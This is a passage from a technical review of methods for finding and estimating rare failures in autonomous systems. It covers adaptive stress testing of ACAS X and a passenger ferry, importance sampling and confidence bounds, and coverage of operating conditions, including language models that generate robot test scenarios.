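The paper concludes that deep learning needs less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. However, its tree-search figures are the average over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, as in the table above, deep learning was about 6 and 16 times faster in two scenarios and much slower in the other, where tree search found a collision almost at once. Even with the factor, deep learning needed 43% as many steps in that scenario. Deep learning's advantage in finding likelier collisions is more consistent, but much of it came from small sensor errors that tree search never eliminated.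 Setting those errors to zero raises the tree-search reward in the first scenario from −131 to −71, close to deep learning's −62.

This comparison also uses $-\ln(1 + M)$ as its reward instead of a true log-density. Here $M$ is how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. On the drone's two passes, this formula gives the single strong gust −1.6 and the three moderate ones −3.3, the reverse of their order under the true log-density. It also penalizes many tiny disturbances, such as those left over from tree search, far too heavily. A tester who wants the most likely failure should therefore check that the reward is the log-density, not just a function that falls as disturbances grow.

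### How far to trust the likelihoods

Even with a correct reward, finding the most likely failure depends on an accurate disturbance model. Suppose the drone's gusts follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation as the bell curve used here, but with more frequent extreme values. The log-density is then $-\sqrt{2}\,|z|$ plus a constant, so the single gust scores −5.7 and the three moderate ones −8.5. The single gust is now about 17 times more likely than the three moderate ones, instead of 7.4 times less likely. The two curves differ most for extreme gusts, which would be the rarest in a few months of wind records.

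Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances are independent over time, while real gusts tend to come in runs. Lipkis and Agogino warn that in plain random sampling, leaving out even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure undiscoverable. AST is less vulnerable because it searches for unlikely sequences. But if the model makes a failure seem far too unlikely, that failure will rank lower and may never be examined. And if the model gives some gusts zero probability, perhaps because the tester capped the wind speed, AST cannot report any failure that requires them.

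AST has another problem, which a perfect model would not solve. It compares exact sequences, while an engineer usually cares about kinds of failure. Suppose gusts follow the earlier bell curve, and the drone fails whenever it meets one gust of at least 4 standard deviations towards the wire, or three in a row of at least 2. The first happens in about 19 passes in 10,000 and the second in about 7. Single strong gusts would therefore cause nearly three times as many failures, because there are more ways for one to occur, even though the most likely failing sequence has three moderate gusts.

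For the same reason, the density of a failing path does not directly measure risk. Density depends on the units. Measuring the drone's sixty gusts in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second would divide the density of every pass by about $2 \times 10^{33}$ without making the drone any safer. Lee and colleagues give a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of their near-collisions between aircraft. Lipkis and Agogino consider such values easy to misread as a sign of exceptionally low risk, especially when a report gives them without context.

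### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known application is ACAS X, software that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which they received as compiled programs. Because the programs' internal state was hidden, the team looked for failures with a tree search over the random seeds that drove the simulation.

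The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots chose when no instruction was active, and their probabilities came from a model fitted to radar records of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed their first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning a violation of the aircraft separation rule from the first section.

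The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The researchers had picked starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then picked the manoeuvres, so these figures are not failure rates. The developers learned how the failures happened. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, the systems exchanged messages in pairs, all three aircraft received conflicting ones, and none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot first flew against the instruction or swerved vertically just as the aircraft were about to pass.

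Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random simulation, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more failures as the time increased, while random simulation found none. This is good evidence that failures of a mature system are too rare to find by chance. It is weaker evidence for AST in particular, because the study did not include a falsification search, which might also have found failures.

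A further experiment looked for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. It ran one simulator for each system, side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the search when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 such failures, from 10 of the positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 positions.

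The researchers found the higher second number reassuring. The comparison of starting positions is probably more informative, since several failures from one position may be nearly the same event. Separate studies estimated how much safer ACAS X is, which neither count measures. They simulated between 100,000 and 75 million encounters and put its near-collision risk 17% to 54% below that of TCAS. The 28 failures are useful because they show a weakness in ACAS X. It waits longer before alerting, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents the wait left too little time to respond.

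The US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel write that both forms of AST contributed to its certification case. Mengshoel also worked on the ACAS X tests. According to the same paper, a later study applied deep reinforcement learning to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and found failures that helped its developers refine it.

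### A flight planner and a passenger ferry

AST assumes that the system under test reacts step by step, but some software does not. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a program that takes a complete flight plan, with airports, waypoints and winds, and computes the path an airliner should fly. They treated each waypoint as one step of the search but ran the program only after the plan was complete. They counted a turn as a failure if the length the program gave for it differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

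Each method had 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. AST produced failures in 4,394 of its runs. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous plans found so far, produced 24 failures, and random plans produced 5. Routes from the navigation database that developers normally use for testing produced none.

The count of 4,394 greatly overstates AST's success. Once AST finds a failure, it keeps varying it to make it more likely, so many of the 4,394 are near-copies. Many also came from plans with the same waypoint twice in a row, which the random model allows but which is unlikely. Only AST found that waypoints which are close together but not identical can also cause the error. In one plan, two waypoints about 486 feet apart produced a turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. It is unclear whether any of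 these failures would matter in flight, because the study did not run the rest of the flight management system.

Moss and colleagues also rewarded severity, so their search maximised a mixture of severity and likelihood. They report that AST's failures were about 13 times as likely as those from random plans, but their formula for this comparison does not fit the values in their table.

Vatle and colleagues tested an earlier version of the navigation software of milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022. The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other boats only by changing speed. AST steered the other boats and added errors to the ferry's estimates of where they were. It found 4,493 collisions in 50,000 simulated crossings when it chose these disturbances directly, and 4,035 in another 50,000 when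 it chose only the random seeds used to generate them. The small difference suggests that testers lose little by treating a simulator as a black box, at least for this ferry.

At first, most of the failures the search found were boats ramming the ferry while it stood still. The researchers therefore redefined failure to include a collision only if the ferry was moving. This removed the least useful cases, but not every useless one. In one remaining collision, a boat heading west at several metres per second turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The researchers call such behaviour irrational. The search would also miss a ferry that stops in front of a stationary object and waits there forever, because no collision occurs.

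### Steering the search towards useful failures

The two most common complaints about AST are that it finds accidents the system could not have avoided and that it finds the same accident repeatedly. The ferry study had both problems. In the crossing study, the pedestrian was to blame in two of the three scenarios. The third revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Lipkis and Agogino attribute the repetition to how AST formulates the problem. The reward has one best answer, so with enough training the top results will all be slight variations of it, whichever solver the tester uses.

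*Reward augmentation* is meant to fix both by adding domain knowledge to the reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried two versions on simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing.

The first version counts a collision as a failure only if the car was sufficiently to blame, meaning that it broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in more than a threshold fraction of time steps. These driving rules define a safe distance and what a driver must do when the distance becomes unsafe. With the study's settings, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle ahead is about 9 m for a car travelling at 11 m/s. In 1,000 sampled runs with the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions. With the new reward, it had broken the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them for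 more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

This works well for excluding blameless accidents, but engineers then see only the failures that the rules allow through. In one excluded type of collision, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that had slowed down and kept to its line. A more cautious car might have stopped earlier, but a search with this reward would never prompt engineers to consider that. Testing ACAS X and TCAS side by side avoids this problem, much as running the ANYmal tests on a second algorithm did, but it misses failures that both systems share.

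To avoid repetition, the second version gives the search a bonus for each failure, in proportion to how much its paths differ, on average, from those of the failures already found. The researchers tested this with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the car | 25 | 15 |
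| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving software, compared with none before. That is a real improvement for a small change, although the pedestrian still caused 60% of the failures. Combining the two versions might remove those as well, but the study left that for future work. However, the bonus can make an unusual failure score higher than a more likely one, so the tester can no longer assume that the top result is the most likely failure. It would be sensible to run the ordinary search first and add the bonus afterwards.

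## Estimating how often the system will fail

A search designed to find failures produces far more of them than ordinary operation would. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during landing. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network failed to detect the runway. Their search produced 571 failures in 999 runs, or 57%, but they estimated the failure rate over ordinary approaches at 0.58%, which would be about six failures in 999 randomly drawn approaches.

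The 57% mostly reflects how good the search was, so a worse search of the same network would have given a lower figure. To estimate a failure rate from such runs, the tester has to correct for choosing dangerous conditions more often than they occur.

### Weighting the runs

*Importance sampling* makes this correction. The tester draws disturbance sequences from a *sampling distribution* $q$ that makes failures common, instead of from the nominal distribution $p$, and gives each run the weight

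$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}$$

If the tester makes a condition 50 times more common than it is in real operation, each run in that condition gets a weight of 1/50. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the invented drone meets strong wind on 1% of its passes, and the tester uses strong wind in half of the simulated runs. Strong-wind runs have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, all in strong wind, the unweighted failure rate is 4%. The weighted estimate is 40 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0008, or 8 failures in 10,000 passes.

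The weighted average is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true failure rate on average over many repetitions. With $\mathbb{1}_F(\mathbf{x})$ equal to one for a failing run and zero otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[w(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}_F(\mathbf{x})\right] = \int \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\mathbf{x})\,q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}$$

$$= \int p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}_F(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = P_{\text{fail}}$$

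The sampling distribution cancels, so the result holds for any $q$ that gives some probability to every failure possible under $p$. If $q$ gives no probability to some kind of failure, the estimate will omit it, and the results won't show the omission.

An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. If one of the drone's light-wind runs had also failed, it would have added 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and more than tripled it, from 0.0008 to 0.0028.

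Long sequences make this much worse. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step, and that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances. If the tester shifts each of the drone's sixty gusts towards the wire by half a standard deviation, the weights still average 1, but a typical run has a weight of about 0.0006, and the standard deviation of the weights is about 1,800. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the batch includes one of the few runs with an enormous weight.

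### Choosing where to sample

Plain sampling draws every run from the nominal distribution and counts the failures. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $1/P_{\text{fail}}$, as *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes. A standard error of 10% of the estimate requires about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million runs if one run in a million fails.

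In principle, the best sampling distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. Every run would then fail and have the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out that writing this distribution down requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$. Practical methods therefore approach this distribution in stages.

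The *cross-entropy method* starts with a family of simple distributions, such as a bell curve for each gust with an adjustable mean. It simulates a batch of passes, keeps the share that came closest to the wire, and refits the means to those passes, using their importance weights. The next batch comes closer, so the method can tighten its threshold and repeat the process until enough passes break the 3 m limit. Corso and colleagues report that testers often keep between 1% and 20% of each batch. A final batch from the fitted distribution gives the weighted estimate.

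These estimates can be wrong if a system fails in more than one way. Delecki and colleagues tested an upright pendulum that a controller has to keep from falling left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by 54% on average. The ten repetitions of the experiment agreed closely, so repeating the estimate would not have exposed the error. The method is unbiased in theory only because a very rare run in which the pendulum falls the other way would receive a huge weight.

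The paper's own method uses a neural network to choose each disturbance from the current state, so it can push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. On four simulated systems, the method's average error was between 2% and 6%. For the pendulum, the estimate is about as accurate as the reference value, which came from roughly 200 failures in ten million plain runs.

*Subset simulation*, also called multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $D$ is the drone's smallest distance from the wire during a pass, then

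$$P(D<3) = P(D<5)\;P(D<4 \mid D<5)\;P(D<3 \mid D<4)$$

If there are three factors of 10% each, the failure rate is one in a thousand, but the tester never has to estimate anything rarer than one in ten. After each level, the program copies the passes that reached it and alters the copies at random, in a way that preserves their nominal probabilities. It rejects changes that take a pass back out of the level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) attributes the method's efficiency to breaking the failure rate into factors. The method doesn't require fitting a family of distributions, which helps when there are many disturbances. But it needs a graded score such as distance, so it would not work on a test that reports only whether the system failed. It may also discard a kind of failure early if the passes leading to it look safe until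 the last moment.

*Bridge sampling* replaces the hard cut-offs with gradual ones. In the version that Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed, each stage multiplies the nominal density by a penalty for safety:

$$\rho_k(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{-\beta_k m(\mathbf{x})}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the pass stayed outside the limit, or zero if it failed. With $\beta_0 = 0$ this is the nominal distribution, and as $\beta_k$ grows, only failures keep any weight. At $\beta_k = 2$ per metre, for example, a pass with a margin of 1 m keeps 14% of its density. If $Z_k$ is the total of $\rho_k$ over all passes, the change from one stage to the next is

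$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\left[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_k\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\right]}$$

The numerator of each ratio is an average over samples from the earlier stage, and the denominator is an average over samples from the later one. Both averages use a "bridge" distribution halfway between the two stages. Multiplying all the ratios by the share of failures in the last stage gives the estimated failure rate. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap well, so the method also trains neural networks to reshape the stages until they resemble each other.

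A test of bridge sampling used simulated rockets landing in wind, with 100 numbers describing the gusts. A landing more than 15 m from the centre of the pad counted as a failure. The safer of two designs failed in about 2.3 of every 100,000 landings. Bridge sampling's estimate of that rate was typically off by about 10%, compared with 105% for plain sampling with the same number of simulations.

The advantage over plain sampling depends on the problem. In a simple mathematical test, plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in a thousand. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the failures formed a thin, curved region, and multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling. Bridge sampling still did best, but it uses the direction in which the score changes fastest. A black-box simulator does not provide that direction, so the tester has to approximate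 it.

### An upper bound from a finite number of runs

An operator deciding whether to fly the drone needs a bound on the failure rate as well as a best guess, such as "with 99.9% confidence, the failure rate is at most one in a thousand." Standard formulas provide such a bound for plain sampling, where each run counts as zero or one, but they do not apply to weighted runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula for weighted runs. Three of the four researchers are at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other is at DNV, a Norwegian company that provides safety assurance for ships, energy and other industries.

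They start with a set of initial conditions that a simplified model considers safe, and use a more realistic simulator to estimate how often the system fails from there. A Gaussian process, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, learns which conditions fail. Most of the time, the program tests the point with the lowest value of

$$|m(\mathbf{x}) - 0.5| - \kappa\,\sigma(\mathbf{x})$$

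where $m$ is the predicted outcome (0 for safe, 1 for failure), $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Low values occur near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and where the model is unsure. Now and then the program tests a random point instead, in case there are failures elsewhere. It then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures.

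In one of Moss and Kochenderfer's test problems, which had two separate failure regions, a search that only refined boundaries gave an estimated failure rate that was off by 94%. Adding exploration and direct sampling of predicted failures reduced the error to 4%.

For the final test, Dietrich and colleagues draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a distribution $s$ over the predicted failure region and the rest from the nominal distribution:

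$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,s(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)\,p(\mathbf{x})$$

Since $q$ is never smaller than $(1-\alpha)\,p$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the cap is 2, which rules out the enormous weights described earlier. Let $Z_i$ now stand for the weight of run $i$ if it fails and zero if it does not, with average $\bar{Z}$ and sample variance $\hat{V}$ over $N$ runs. Then, with confidence $1-\beta$,

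$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The square-root term accounts for the scatter in the results. The last term depends only on the number of runs, the confidence level and $\alpha$.

In the cruise-control experiment, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², and the realistic one only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the supposedly safe set, and the true failure rate, estimated from 100 million plain runs, was 0.00845. As the number of runs $N$ grew, the gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank nearly in proportion to $1/N$, while the gap for plain sampling shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the gap by a factor of almost ten with the weighted bound, compared with about three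 with plain sampling. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because the results keep some scatter as long as some runs come from the nominal distribution, and the square-root term eventually dominates.

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to stay above 0.92 m after the first second and below 1.5 m throughout a five-second flight. With a million runs, $\alpha = 0.15$ and a confidence level of 99.9999%, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the bound from plain sampling was 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137.

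DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account of the work for a wider audience, says the method gave lower variance and tighter bounds in the quadrotor case too. The bound was only 3.5% tighter, and the paper reports just one pair of values for the quadrotor and no variances. Chance or rounding probably helped, because the result is slightly better than the formula predicts. Even a search that located the failures perfectly would give a bound of about 0.0139 on average, and this search missed some of them. The cruise-control result is better evidence, and it is the only one mentioned in the paper's abstract.

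### When the bound beats plain sampling

Both experiments had failure rates of around 1%, which is far too high for most safety-critical products. For rarer failures, the fixed overhead becomes the main problem.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, 99.9% confidence and 10,000 runs, $\ln(2/0.001)$ is about 7.6, and the fixed charge is

$$\frac{7 \times 7.6}{3 \times 9{,}999} \times 2 \approx 0.0035$$

The bound cannot go below this value, however safe the system is. With plain sampling, 10,000 runs without a failure give a bound five times lower, $\ln(1000)/10{,}000 \approx 0.0007$, by the zero-event rule used earlier for road testing.

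The table extends the comparison to larger numbers of runs. The last column is calculated for a search that locates the failures perfectly and results exactly as expected, so a real search would need higher failure rates to do better in the comparison.

| Runs | Plain bound if nothing fails | Weighted bound if nothing fails | Weighted bound is tighter if the true rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
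| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0035 | about 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.00007 | 0.00035 | about 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000007 | 0.000035 | about 0.011% |

In every row, the weighted bound is better only if plain sampling would already have produced between about 105 and 150 failures. The comparison also leaves out the runs used to locate the failure region.

For very rare failures, the method therefore needs more passes than plain sampling. If the hypothetical drone's operator wanted 99.9% confidence that no more than one pass in a million breaks the limit, plain sampling would take about 6.9 million passes without a breach. The weighted bound would take at least 35 million, or about 18 million at best with a small $\alpha$.

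A better formula could lower the fixed term, but not by enough to match the plain bound. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs come from the nominal distribution, and only those can reveal a kind of failure that the search missed entirely. If such a failure occurred in 0.14% of passes, there would still be about one chance in a thousand that none of the 5,000 runs included it. So no formula can give a valid 99.9% bound below about 0.0014, twice the plain bound, from these runs unless it assumes something about where failures can occur.

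Importance sampling is still useful for rare events, because its estimates can be much more accurate than those of plain sampling, as the rocket example shows. But an accurate estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the sampling reached, and a guarantee must also cover any it missed. DNV writes that importance sampling can substantially improve efficiency when failures are very rare, which seems right for the estimate but not for the bound. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million without millions of runs, a developer needs some other argument that the search found every important kind of failure.

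### If the nominal distribution is wrong

All of these methods assume that the nominal distribution is known. Sinha and colleagues state this assumption and warn that a gap between the assumed and real conditions could create overconfidence. In the runway study, Moss and Kochenderfer's team modelled the approach angle as a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. They stress that the estimated failure rate depends largely on such choices, and that flight data would make the estimate more realistic. Dietrich and colleagues gave every initial condition in the cruise-control set the same probability, so their figure of 0.00845 is not an estimate of how often real cars would crash.

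In the drone example, the tester assumed strong wind on 1% of passes and estimated a failure rate of 0.0008. If strong wind actually occurs on 10% of passes, the correct weight for those runs is 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the failure rate is 0.008, ten times the estimate. If glare, which does not depend on the wind, had accounted for half of the estimated rate, the same error in the wind would make the true rate only 5.5 times the estimate.

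The error grows if a failure requires several strong gusts. Suppose the drone fails only after strong gusts in three consecutive seconds, and the tester believes that each second has a 0.1% chance of a strong gust, independently of the others. Such a run could begin in any of 58 seconds of a 60-second pass, so the estimated failure rate is about $58 \times 0.001^3$, or one pass in 17 million. If the real chance of a gust is 1%, the failure rate is about one pass in 17,000. A tenfold error in the chance of a gust therefore makes the estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of a thousand.

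The 99.9% confidence level accounts only for random variation in the sample of simulated runs, so it would be the same whether the wind model was correct or badly wrong.

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured how much this matters even when the analyst has good data and the right type of curve. They used a problem with a known answer, the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than five standard deviations above its mean, which is about 3 in 10 million. The analyst fits a bell curve to a limited number of observations, then estimates the chance by importance sampling. When the nominal 95% confidence intervals ignored the error in the fitted curve, they contained the true value only 2% of the time with 100 observations and 19% of the time with 10,000.

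Intervals that included the fitting error contained the true value about 95% of the time, as they should. But with 100 observations, they were on average more than 40 times as wide as the probability being estimated. A drone operator with only a few months of wind records could easily get similarly wide intervals.

In a more realistic example, the same researchers estimated how often an automated car would crash when another car cut in front of it. They fitted their traffic model to 12,304 recorded lane changes. Including the fitting error raised the upper bound on the crash probability by a factor of about 1.5. Reducing this part of the uncertainty would require more traffic data, not more simulations.

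Even a small change in the assumed conditions can cause failures. In the valley task, other researchers had proved that the car's neural-network controller would reach its target score from a range of starting positions if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller fell short of that score about 16 times in a million.

Testers can check the effect of such changes without new simulations. Huang and colleagues reused their existing runs and recalculated the weights for many alternative traffic models that the data could also support. A drone tester could do the same for a windier site if the original runs included enough strong gusts, but the guarantee would be weaker. If the new model makes some gusts ten times as likely, the cap on the weights at $\alpha = 0.5$ rises from 2 to 20, and the fixed term in the guarantee for 10,000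 runs rises from 0.0035 to 0.035.

Errors in the assumed conditions matter less when comparing two systems, because both face the same conditions. Sinha and colleagues compared two neural-network drivers on randomly generated racetracks. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but one had an extremely low score about 25 times in a million and the other about 9.5 times. A different mix of tracks would change both rates, but the ranking is probably more reliable than either number. The ranking could still reverse, because the two drivers failed in different ways and a new mix might favour the one that now looks worse.

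## Whether the search covered the conditions that matter

A failure-rate estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the sampling never reached, so a developer also needs evidence that the tests reached everything important. That evidence is usually a coverage figure, such as a claim that the tests covered 100% of the operating conditions. Coverage figures are easy to misread because "coverage" can mean at least three things, and a set of tests can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

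### Conditions, combinations and ways of failing

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the range of conditions a system's designers intend it to handle, such as places, weather, speeds and times of day. *ODD coverage* is the share of the listed conditions that the tests have included. *Combination coverage* is the share of pairs, triples or larger groups of conditions that the tests have combined. *Failure-mode coverage* is the share of the distinct ways of failing that the tests have revealed.

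Suppose the operator of the invented drone lists five conditions (wind speed, wind direction, sunlight, slack in the wire and battery charge) and divides each into four levels. Testing every combination would take $4^5 = 1{,}024$ tests, but covering every pair of levels from two different conditions takes only 16. There are ten ways to choose two conditions and 16 combinations of levels for each, which makes 160 pairs. Each test covers ten pairs, so 16 tests cover them all if no pair repeats, and such an arrangement exists for five conditions with four levels.

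| Aim | Tests needed | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level once | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| Every pair | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| Every triple | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the drone breaks its limit only when strong wind, low sun and a slack wire occur together. Four tests can give 100% ODD coverage with only a one in 16 chance of including that combination. Sixteen tests can cover every pair of conditions and still have only a one in four chance of including it.

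Even a test that includes all three conditions may not reveal the failure, because the gusts differ from pass to pass. If 5% of passes in those conditions fail, the tester needs 59 passes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Running 59 passes for each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 60,000 passes.

Operators would most like to know failure-mode coverage, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many failure modes exist. Testers can calculate the other two figures because they wrote the list of items to be covered.

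### A drone in a mine

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, show how much a search depends on its list of conditions. They tested a simulated drone surveying an underground mine, using five yes-or-no conditions: whether the route turned a corner, whether an obstacle blocked it, whether a waypoint lay near a wall, whether the mine was lit, and whether a person was present. These combine into 32 situations. The program picks situations at random, marks them on a grid, and checks that the drone avoids collisions and slows down near people. In total darkness, the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar.

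The researchers' fuller description of the mine also includes dust, moisture, airflow, methane and moving machinery, and yields thousands of combinations. A tester could therefore cover all 32 situations in the grid without flying the drone through dust. The researchers say the possible situations are limitless and present their grid as a starting point.

To check that the method finds problems, they added three faults, such as a three-second delay in detecting people. All three led to violations. A follow-up study, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), compared random situations with ones that expert rules scored as risky, such as dark, narrow tunnels. Proma created five faulty versions of the flight software and ran each ten times with each method. The risky situations exposed the fault in 48 of 50 runs, and the random ones in 12 of 50.

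The gap is smaller if the aim is to find each fault at least once, since the random runs found four of the five. The study doesn't report how many times the unaltered software failed in the risky situations. The drone in the earlier study crashed in darkness without any added fault, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened anyway. Concentrating on risky situations still seems sensible when time is short, but it lowers ODD coverage and depends on the experts' rules being right.

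### Where scenarios come from

The European Commission's rules for automated vehicles describe two ways to produce scenarios. A data-based approach sorts through recorded events, and a knowledge-based approach uses expert analysis to identify hazards systematically. Recorded events are realistic but seldom include rare ones. The rules therefore say that critical scenarios should go beyond the values already in databases.

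One expert method the rules allow is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each command could be unsafe. For the drone, the command "move away from the wire" could be missing, come too late, stop too soon, or move the drone closer to another wire. The analysts then look for possible causes, such as glare that hides the wire from the camera and delays the command.

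STPA can reveal dangers that have never occurred, but it can also produce far more scenarios than anyone can run. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out that only a small share of these scenarios will be *edge cases*, the rare situations at the limits of the ODD. Their system runs on a laptop and uses language models to look for edge cases. One model writes four scenarios at a time from a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements. A different model criticises them, and the first revises them.

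A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or reaches less than 75% of its targets on average, the program requests similar scenarios. Otherwise it requests scenarios unlike the recent ones.

The researchers tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the language models and 512 with each of two random generators. The robot succeeded in about four-fifths of runs in random layouts, but it succeeded less often and collided more in the language models' layouts. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15.

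The models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed. Both random generators placed one to 20 tiles, but one placed one to ten obstacles and the other placed five to ten. Some of the extra failures may come from more crowded rooms, and random layouts with the maximum numbers would have been a useful comparison. Some of the models' layouts had more than ten obstacles, which exceeded the researchers' limit.

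The language models also covered the room less evenly. They tended to place obstacles in eight compass directions and in patterns such as circles and T-junctions, and the two worst scenarios were versions of the same idea. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the system alongside random generation, and acknowledge that the system has no absolute measure of coverage. Language models might suggest hazards that an engineer would forget, but this experiment barely tested this because their scenarios could contain only obstacles and tiles.

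### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. In the drone example, the four areas might contain:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: light wind, which the drone has passed many tests in | Area 2: low sun, which testers know makes it misjudge the wire |
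| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual pylon that it would handle correctly | Area 3: a hazard that nobody has thought of |

*Verification* tests the known dangers in area 2, and *validation* looks for the unknown ones in area 3. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original because it deals explicitly with area 3. Finding a new failure moves it to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

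The EU rules classify scenarios by what happens in them. *Nominal* scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations in normal operation, such as a car ahead slowing down. *Critical* scenarios involve edge cases or weaknesses in how the system works, and *failure* scenarios involve components breaking down. Low-sun glare remains a critical scenario under the EU rules even after engineers discover it and fix the problem, but in the ISO scheme it moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 1 (known and not hazardous). A manufacturer can therefore have plenty of scenarios in all three EU classes and still have many hazardous scenarios left to discover.

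Under the EU rules, manufacturers should generate scenarios beyond a prescribed minimum set, and authorities should check for "reasonable coverage". The rules suggest minimum coverage thresholds but give no numbers.

### Searching for many kinds of failure

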